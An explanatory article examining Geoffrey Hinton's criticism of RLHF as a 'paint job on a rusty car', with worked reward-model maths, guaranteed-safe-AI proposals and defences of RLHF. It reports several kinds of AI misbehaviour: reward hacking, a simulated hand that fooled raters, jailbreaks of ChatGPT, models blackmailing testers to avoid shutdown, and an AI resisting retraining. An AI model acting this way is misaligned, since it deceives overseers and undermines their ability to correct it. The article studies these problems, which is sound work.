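# Geoffrey Hinton's criticism of RLHF as a "paint job" on a rusty car

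## What Hinton said and how RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated higher. Developers use it to turn a language model, which on its own only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and reports that all the leading labs use it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called RLHF "a pile of crap" and compared it to painting a rusty car to sell it.

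Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on artificial intelligence (University of Toronto, *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, 2026). He has worked since 1972 on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. He left Google in April 2023 and has since spent much of his time warning about the dangers of AI.

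### The remark and its source

Hinton's rusty car comparison is part of a longer passage in which he likens an AI model to a huge piece of software with "gazillions of bugs". He describes RLHF as going through the bugs afterwards and trying to plug each one, like the boy who put his finger in the dyke. He objects that nobody should design software this way, and that a designer should aim from the start for "some kind of guarantees". He makes the same point by comparing RLHF to painting a rusty car in order to sell it. The remark is best known as "paint job on a rusty car", a phrase from a headline that condensed the passage.

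The "paint job" headline leaves out the milder of Hinton's two criticisms. A finger in a dyke does stop the leak at that spot, but there are too many holes to find. In Hinton's story, the seller paints the car so that the buyer won't notice the rust, which the paint does nothing to repair. A reader could well accept that RLHF fixes faults one at a time and leaves an unknown number behind, and still deny that it fixes none. The two criticisms therefore need different evidence.

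Hinton also asks for "guarantees". A guarantee here is an assurance, from a system's design or a proof, that the system will stay within stated limits in every case covered. Testing alone cannot provide one, because it covers only the cases somebody tried. The request is slightly surprising from Hinton, because neural networks succeeded without the kind of assurance their critics wanted. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he talked about Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 critique of simple neural networks convinced many researchers that the whole approach was hopeless. Hinton thinks they expected a proper learning algorithm to come with a guarantee of finding the answer. His own side never found such a guarantee: "we just found an algorithm that would find pretty good solutions". His positions are consistent, because assurance that training will succeed is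 different from assurance that the finished system will stay within its limits. But his call for guarantees leaves open what sort a neural network could have.

The remark is known from an article on the technology news site OfficeChai, online by June 2025, which quotes Hinton but does not name an interview, so the date, the interviewer and the question he was answering are unknown. In the Edinburgh interview, Hinton said that the most urgent problem in AI is whether people can develop superintelligent beings and keep them under control, and that nobody knows how, but his answer on that subject does not mention RLHF and so does not help to identify when or where he made the remark. A firmly dated source for his later views is his October 2025 conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed.

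A much more favourable comparison is also attributed to Hinton. In a post reported to be from March 2023, he likened RLHF to parenting a precocious child. Parents who praise a child for admitting to breaking a window hope the child will be honest about other things too, and to some extent this works. In machine learning this is called generalisation, which means applying what was learned from some cases to cases not seen in training. The paint comparison suggests no such effect, because paint stays on the surface. There is no record of how Hinton would reconcile the two comparisons, and it is unclear which came first because the paint remark is undated.

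The child and car comparisons share one feature, which is that the feedback comes late, when the child is already precocious and the car is already built. They describe RLHF accurately on this point, because it adjusts a model that has already had most of its training.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the network receives passages from a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document.

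A base model continues text plausibly, which doesn't always help the user. Given "How do I reset my router?", it might produce instructions, or it might produce four more questions about routers, because some web pages are lists of questions. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes assistant behaviour from next-token prediction, which is what pretraining optimises. The training text also contains insults, errors and instructions for crimes, and a good predictor of text has to be able to predict those too. If the software Hinton describes has gazillions of bugs, most of them enter during pretraining.

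Developers begin to close the gap by having people write good replies to a range of requests, then training the model on them by the same next-word method as before. This is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Afterwards the model usually answers when someone asks it something. But good examples are expensive to write, and each shows only one acceptable reply. It doesn't show which of two other replies would have been worse, or by how much.

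Comparisons supply that information, and people find them easier to give. The early work on RLHF dealt with simulated robots and video games, and the RLHF Book uses an example from that period, asking which of two backflips is better. Almost anyone can watch both and pick the better one, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for the right angles, speeds and landing. Tact in a refusal and clarity in a summary are also easier to recognize than to define. So a rater sees a request with two answers and picks one. This also avoids the problem that one rater's seven out of ten is another's five. A rater who ranks four answers supplies six comparisons at once.

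*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others with popularising RLHF. It divides the method into collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the main model against that reward model. The mathematics is in the last two steps.

### The reward model

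Training will produce far more answers than people could ever read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the usual way of fitting these scores, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to rank things from the results of paired contests. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

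P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Scores of 10 and 9 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap between them. The scale has no zero point, so no score means "true" or "safe". A high score means that raters would probably choose this answer over the others on offer, though all of them, including this one, may be bad.

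To fit the scores, developers adjust the reward model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each rater's recorded choice. The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the error is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, so unlikely choices move the scores most. The fitted scores don't show how strongly each rater preferred an answer. If 73 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, the two scores settle one point apart. They settle at the same distance if all 100 raters can barely tell the answers apart and each would choose A 73% of the time.

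In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, more bluntly called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that it gives high scores to the kind of answer that raters statistically seem to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem correctly. This is close to Hinton's complaint, because a hurried car buyer also judges by appearance.

### The reinforcement learning step

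The model trained on example answers then writes an answer to each request in a batch, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, for years usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the weights so that answers that score better than expected become more probable and those that score worse become less probable. The process repeats with new requests. No one reads most of these answers or edits individual ones. Every update shifts weights that the model uses for all its answers, so the image of a finger in the dyke describes the mechanism only loosely, though it may still describe the result.

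The aim of all this practice is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

expected reward - beta × (divergence from the starting model)

Expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, which is the model as it was when this step began. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each of the new model's answers by that answer's probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and rises as the new model favours answers that the starting model would seldom have given. Beta is a number the developers choose to set how strongly the divergence is penalised.

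Why charge for movement at all? The reward model learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. On ordinary answers its scores are a tolerable guide to what people think. On strange ones they are guesswork, and a process that hunts for high scores will sooner or later find strange answers that score well for no good reason. This is reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what was wanted. Karpathy, in the passage that Willison reproduced, gave it as the reason why developers cannot run RLHF for too long. The penalty holds the model near the region where the scores still mean something. (For mathematics and code, developers now also use automatic checks of whether an answer is right, which depend less on anyone's taste.)

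To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the starting model is equally likely to choose answer A or B, their scores are again 2 and 1, and beta is 1.

| How often the model gives A | Expected reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

Always giving A, the better answer, earns the most reward but ranks last overall, behind making no change. The best mix gives A 73% of the time. That share rises above 99.99% if beta falls to 0.1 and drops to about 52% if beta rises to 10. The lower a developer sets beta, the more the new model can differ from the old one, and the more the developer has to trust the reward model.

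These numbers follow a general rule. At the exact optimum, the probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score/beta), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero, however well it might score. In theory, then, this step redistributes probability among things the model could already say. This supports the paint job comparison only weakly, because a base model gives some tiny probability to nearly any text, so redistribution can change behaviour drastically. The divergence also compares the two models only by their answers, so it doesn't directly limit changes to the weights, and real training only approximates the optimum.

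Under the same rule, however, RLHF does not guarantee that a harmful answer will never appear. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries, the reward model scores that answer 5 points below every alternative, and beta is 1. The optimum cuts the answer's frequency to about once in 15,000, so a million such requests would still produce it nearly 70 times.

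## Hinton's case against RLHF

Hinton makes four claims in this remark: a model has too many faults to fix one by one, sound engineering starts from guarantees, RLHF hides faults without removing them, and companies use it to sell the product. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a company that cares only about sales could still sell a sound product.

### Too many faults to fix

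Developers test a chatbot on a limited set of requests, and then the public sends it millions of others. Some users want to make it misbehave, and they need only one request that works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI spent months evaluating it in detail, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

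The reweighting rule for RLHF's ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/beta). This multiplier can be tiny but never zero, so every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

If the starting model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point below all the alternatives, the ideal result with beta at 0.5 still gives the bad answer about 0.14% of the time, or once in 730 tries. With beta at 0.1, the figure is about 0.00005%, or once in roughly 2 million. Lowering beta further would make bad answers rarer still, but it would also magnify the reward model's mistakes. The last column shows what happens if the reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 1 point above the others.

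| Beta | Bad answer scored 1 point lower | Bad answer wrongly scored 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99.6% |

The wording of the request also affects the result, because it changes how likely the starting model is to give the bad answer. Suppose a user finds a wording that makes the starting model give the bad answer 90% of the time. With the correct one-point gap, the ideal result of training would still give it 55% of the time at beta 0.5, but only 0.04% of the time at beta 0.1. An average over ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get.

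In practice, training only approximates this optimum. It uses answers that the model produces, so once an answer becomes rare, training has few chances to lower its probability further.

Hinton is right, then, that some faults will remain, but how much that matters depends on the fault. A rude reply once in 2 million requests is a nuisance, but if one request in 2 million produced usable instructions for making a pathogen, that would be a serious problem for any popular product.

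### Hidden faults

In his conversation with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton compared RLHF to training a dog to behave nicely. Stewart asked how much control a model's operators have, using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok as his example. Hinton answered that they control what they reinforce, but that this shaping of the model's behaviour is "fairly superficial" and someone else can later take the same model and shape it differently.

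A little further on, Hinton said that to predict the next word of a half-read document, a model has to work out what kind of person wrote it and continue as that person would. Because the training text has all kinds of authors, the model must be able to adopt any personality. Hinton didn't connect this to RLHF, but it is probably the best argument for the paint comparison. On this view, RLHF sets the default personality but leaves the others in place, and an odd request or further training can bring them out.

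When Stewart suggested that the models are agnostic about good and bad and simply do what people ask, Hinton replied that they are "no longer agnostic" after human reinforcement, because they all now try to do what people reinforced. This concedes more to RLHF than the paint comparison does, since paint doesn't change how a car behaves. But it doesn't settle how deep the change goes, because a model that tries to do what people reinforced can still be trained to do something else.

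The point about reshaping does not by itself show that RLHF is superficial, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain any part of its behaviour, including what it learned in pretraining. Calling RLHF superficial means little unless it is far easier to undo than other things the model has learned, and only experiments can show whether it is. The point also applies only to people who can retrain the model. Anyone can do so if the weights are free to download, but someone typing into a company's website can't.

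Hinton has given one concrete, if odd, example of RLHF hiding something. He believes that AI systems are already conscious. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that models deny this mainly because they copy what most people believe, but partly because companies don't want the public to think of them as conscious and have used human reinforcement to make them deny it. The example fits his claim, since the training would change what the model reports without changing whether it is conscious. But it persuades only those who share his view of machine consciousness, because if the models aren't conscious, the same training made them more accurate.

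### Which faults better RLHF could fix

A less contentious example comes from a 2023 survey of RLHF by Casper and colleagues. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead, because the raters couldn't distinguish this from grasping.

Casper and colleagues class the underlying problem as tractable, even though this looks like a perfect case of paint over rust. The problem is that raters see only part of what is going on, and by "tractable" they mean that developers could address it within RLHF by doing RLHF better, for instance by showing raters more. They put careless mistakes, malicious raters and unrepresentative raters in the same group. OpenAI, for example, had reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

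Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. One such problem is that people cannot judge work that is too hard for them. In a study they cite, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Another is that people can be misled. The reward model learns what people approve of, so training will reward a confident falsehood whenever it wins approval. More careful raters make this rarer, but training still rewards approval. Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction between fundamental problems and others is not sharp.

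Hinton told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like trying to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people's values conflict. A more representative set of raters would record that conflict more accurately but wouldn't resolve it, and the reward model would still reduce it to one score per answer.

The survey partly supports Hinton's account of what is wrong with RLHF, but its conclusion is less severe. It recommends that developers address the fundamental problems either by not using RLHF or by compensating with other safety measures, preferably several that overlap, so that one can catch what another misses. It also asks companies to disclose how they use RLHF so that outsiders can audit them. Adding safeguards to RLHF makes sense only if RLHF does some good.

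### The motive

Hinton told Stewart that Google had chatbots before ChatGPT came out but kept them from the public because it worried about the bad things they would say. He told Zhao that Google also didn't want to interfere with its search business. He thinks OpenAI released a chatbot because there were huge amounts of money to be made and the first company to release one would get a lot of it. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he said in an interview reported by Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. He added that researchers mostly follow their curiosity.

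Together, these remarks make a reasonable case. Google held back because of what a chatbot might say in public, and RLHF is good at changing what a chatbot says, so it removed the obstacle to selling one.

A company that uses RLHF to help sell a model may still fix real faults in it, so the profit motive doesn't show whether a given fix is real. The motive does suggest where to look for neglected faults, because a company chasing quick sales will attend most to the faults that customers notice. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming greed, since human raters can only mark down the faults they notice.

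### What a guarantee could mean for a neural network

The demand for guarantees is most convincing in older kinds of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Nobody would now certify a bridge by driving lorries over it and patching the cracks. Even so, bridge engineers have only made failure rare and can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse.

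Testing can support a claim about failure rates, but a weaker one than people tend to assume. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without anyone having to intervene. They write that it probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. If other drivers became more aggressive around such cars, for example, the old record would no longer apply. Even "probably" is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

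Hinton himself has explained why ordinary software is an awkward comparison. To write a normal program, he told Stewart, a programmer works out in detail how to solve a problem and tells the computer exactly what to do. Neural networks "aren't like that at all". People write only the rules for adjusting the connection strengths, and the network gets everything else from data. The journalist Robert Wright goes further in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (Wright, 2026), describing a technology that in important senses designs itself.

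This makes "bug" a poor word for a language model's faults. A program has a bug when some part of it doesn't do what its programmer meant it to do, but nobody has planned what each part of a language model should do or written down the right answer to every request. It also weakens the advice to design the system properly from the start, because nobody designs the part that misbehaves. If Hinton's demand is to make sense for neural networks, the guarantee has to come from something other than the network's design.

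The proposal closest to Hinton's demand is what Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", in which the guarantee comes from three components around the network. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action, and a safety specification defines, also mathematically, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below a set limit. The AI acts only if the proof succeeds. The network can remain a black box because the proof may cover only its output.

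One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would rule out sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The verifier would let a sequence through only if it could show the risk was below a set limit.

RLHF rates poorly by the standards of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". The paper ranks ways of specifying safety from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. A pool of human judges relying on intuition and preference is at level 1. The paper also considers learning a specification from human data, as a reward model does, but argues that the data rarely determine a single specification and that people can't interpret the resulting model.

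Dalrymple and colleagues, however, describe several difficulties in applying their own approach to chatbots. A rule against harmful advice is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would need an enormous amount of detail. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

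The main objection concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme only moves the problem, because its proponents now have to convince everyone that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 - e)^n. With an error of one in a thousand per step, that assurance is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, and faster theorem-proving would not improve either number.

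Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay from inside the project, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be all that matters for safety. The essay also proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a cautious backup when events depart from the model's predictions. It counts a proof that some failure has at most a 1% chance as a kind of guarantee, between total certainty and a mere estimate.

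Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no person could check. They accept elsewhere that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down.

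The dispute matters less for narrow tasks. A proof about software, or a proof that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, needs only a modest world model. Guarantees of the sort Hinton wants are most plausible for such tasks. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's affiliation on the 2024 paper, has since written a new plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. It starts with the gap between how much software AI agents can write and how much of it people can verify, and turns to other fields of science and engineering later. Nobody has shown how to write the specification for a general chatbot, which is what RLHF was meant to improve.

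### AI as a mother

One modest remedy Hinton proposes instead is to choose the pretraining data more carefully. He told Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and that developers shouldn't train models on them either. This would address a model's flaws where they form, though he doesn't expect it to solve the whole problem.

Hinton's ambitious proposal is to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. He presented it at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as reported by Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He assumes that AI will become much more intelligent than people, and the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution made this work by shaping the mother so that she can't bear the sound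 of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it.

He also argues that the arrangement would last. A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code to delete its concern for people, but it wouldn't want to. He told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI went bad anyway, the other AI mothers might keep it under control.

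As a guarantee, this clearly doesn't meet the standard he sets for RLHF. Hinton said at the conference that "most of them" won't want to lose the instinct, but a guarantee has to cover the rest too. He told Zhao that the idea "may be feasible" and that he had held it for only a few months. He also doesn't say how to build it. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, he called for "intelligent design" of AI that cares about people more than about itself, and complained that almost no resources go into working out how to do this.

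An AI that truly cares about people may well want to go on caring, but the argument that the instinct would last also takes for granted the hardest step, which is producing such an AI and telling it apart from one that only behaves as if it cared. Hinton's account of how evolution produced the instinct relies partly on rewards for being nice to the baby, which sounds rather like RLHF.

In principle, the proposal answers the paint complaint. A model that cared about people would have no underlying flaws to hide, and its good behaviour would carry over to cases that no rater had seen. Hinton has in effect changed what he is asking for. In his call for guarantees, which was online by June 2025, before his first known account of the maternal idea, he asked for limits that a system cannot exceed. By December he was telling Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so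 people have to make it not want to.

Hinton's objection to Stewart, that somebody else can take the same model and reshape it, still applies to an AI with a maternal instinct. Even if the AI is reluctant to change itself, someone with a copy of its weights could retrain it. The AI could perhaps resist retraining, but then its developers couldn't correct the instinct if they had built it slightly wrong.

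## The case for RLHF

No one who works on RLHF is known to have replied to Hinton's remark, but defenders of the method have answered much the same criticism from other people. They argue that training on rated answers changes behaviour far beyond those answers, that researchers needed RLHF before they could study harder problems, and that better methods build on it.

### Generalisation

Unlike plugging one hole in a dyke, RLHF can also reduce problems it didn't target. If training makes a model less likely to give racist answers, the model will probably give fewer sexist ones too, even if no rater saw a sexist answer. Hinton himself relied on this effect when he compared RLHF to praising a child for owning up to a broken window.

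The best-known early evidence is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors, whom OpenAI picked with a screening test, supplied the human judgments. The model first learned to imitate example replies to about 13,000 requests. The contractors also ranked competing answers to about 33,000 requests, and the reward model learned from those rankings. Reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 requests without human labels.

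The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Raters' preference for InstructGPT is weaker evidence against Hinton than it looks, because RLHF trains a model to produce what raters like. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just picked up the tastes of particular raters. But they too could have been responding to surface improvements that left the underlying flaws in place, as a paint job does on a rusty car.

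Errors of fact are a better test of Hinton's criticism. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. These gains are a real but incomplete repair to the model.

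InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training. Almost all the data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet the model could answer questions about code and follow requests in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 wrote several more requests for stories. GPT-3 could do such tasks when the request was carefully worded, so RLHF seems to have made an existing ability the default. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the examples by hand and didn't measure how often the behaviour carried over. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

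Generalisation can also spread unwanted behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because there were too many factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

The results on insulting and hateful text are more worrying. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no less than GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive it produced much more. It had learned to obey rather than to be decent. OpenAI had decided to let these models comply with harmful requests, and planned to train refusals later. Still, these results suggest that raters may teach a general lesson they didn't intend, which is a better reason to worry than unplugged holes.

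### A first step

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, makes a more modest case. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate a model's actions by how much they would like the consequences, then train the model to take the actions they rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he writes that he always expected simple versions of this to run into problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

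Before 2017, he recalls, most researchers he talked to objected that human judgments cost too much to train on, so they took no interest in the deeper difficulties. He built the simple version of RLHF partly to get people working on its flaws. Researchers can get some idea from arguments of how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building the system and watching it. More ambitious proposals use the same methods. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training still depends on learning from that judge's expensive verdicts.

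Christiano also addresses an objection very close to Hinton's, that RLHF "covers up problems". He grants that RLHF produces models that don't do bad-looking things, and that some things look fine but are bad. He answers that researchers can still find these problems by training models without RLHF, or by training one with deliberately weak judges and having stronger judges check what got past them. He also doubts that visible faults would lead anyone to make deeper repairs, since companies would use some other quick fix or adopt RLHF later.

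The first part of this answer works for researchers who have the base model, but not for buyers, who see only the finished model. The second part is a plausible guess about how companies behave.

Christiano wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as one too rare to appear in training, or one where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. He doesn't claim that better RLHF means better alignment. He and Hinton both think RLHF leaves the hardest problems unsolved, but they disagree about whether an incomplete fix is worth having.

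### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments under Christiano's post that an incomplete fix could do harm if it helped companies sell AI before it was safe. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

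Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on well-written dialogues, with no reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT results are some evidence against this. About 73% of the time, raters preferred the full RLHF model to a baseline trained only on example replies. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how many customers would have noticed.

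The two men disagreed less when they compared numerical estimates. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the release had brought it forward by eight to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such AI. These guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF's share would be smaller.

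Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. He considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. He was relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the example is good evidence only if that guess was correct.

Habryka's argument fits Hinton's account of why Google held its chatbots back. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things, and RLHF let developers control this much more precisely. On this view, RLHF did make the chatbots sellable. But Habryka's complaint depends on RLHF working well enough to turn an unsaleable model into a popular one, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "a pile of crap". Oddly, Christiano defends RLHF partly by playing down how much it improved the product.

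RLHF's commercial appeal also gives developers a reason to use it, an advantage that Hinton doesn't discuss. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF at first made their models worse at some standard tests, a drop they call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning step. RLHF could only do good if developers adopted it, and they may never adopt a safety method that makes their models much less capable.

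### Helping people judge

Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, has long expected plain RLHF to fail. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he pointed out that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while people's ability to judge those tasks doesn't improve with them. RLHF should start to fail once the tasks are too hard for people to judge reliably. His remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone.

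Leike's main premise is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Most people can tell which smartphone they prefer, though they couldn't build one. Code is harder to judge, because a person reading a large program will miss subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a faulty line and gives an input that makes the program fail, the person can check that claim. People can then judge programs they couldn't have judged alone, and the developer trains the model that wrote the code on those better judgments. In principle the process can repeat, with each round's assistants helping people train better ones for the next.

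Leike recommends planting errors to test whether AI help works. Someone inserts a subtle flaw into a real answer, and a rater sees either the original or the altered version, with or without AI help. The experimenters know where the flaw is, so they can score the rater even on a task that nobody can fully judge. Raters found more flaws in summaries when OpenAI gave them AI-written criticisms, though Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle.

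An obvious weakness of the repeated version is that later assistants do work that people can't check directly. Leike worried that a model might recognise that a task was too hard for its judges and that it could therefore do whatever it liked. The premise also has exceptions, and he mentioned cryptography as one source.

Three years later Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported mixed results in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He wrote that simple interventions work very well on current models. Several leading models from early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some example replies, prompts for reinforcement learning and AI-generated data for reward modelling, the same ingredients used to train InstructGPT. In the company's tests, blackmail fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

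That result supports the claim that RLHF is a useful base. It also looks a bit like plugging a hole, since Anthropic found a particular fault and made data to fix it. Leike says Anthropic made little progress on the problem that scalable oversight was meant to solve, despite spending much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer. He adds that current methods only work if people can read and understand what models produce, and that aligning AI far beyond human understanding remains unsolved. He hopes to solve this by first building AI that is as good as people at alignment research, whose work people could still check.

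### Written principles and AI feedback

In plain RLHF, the model learns the developer's aims from thousands of separate choices by raters. Developers can instead write the aims down and have an AI model apply them. Anthropic has trained its Claude models this way since 2023 and calls the method Constitutional AI. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses its constitution to write practice conversations and suitable replies, and to rank possible responses. Developers can use these rankings as they use human ones, without changing the reward model or the reinforcement learning step.

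Using an AI judge to compare responses against written principles is much cheaper than using human raters, and outsiders can read the principles. Human raters' standards are harder to see, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But an AI judge may misread the principles or miss the same faults as the model it is judging. Because earlier Claude models help train later ones, a mistake could also pass from one generation to the next.

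The current constitution gives reasons for its principles instead of just listing rules. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the reasons to help Claude handle new situations. The news site The Decoder describes Anthropic's example of how a rule could go wrong. Anthropic fears that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might come to care more about ticking boxes than about helping people. InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin was a small case of the same problem. Anthropic therefore limits rigid rules to a few critical matters.

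OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did this because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also retired most of its detailed style rules.

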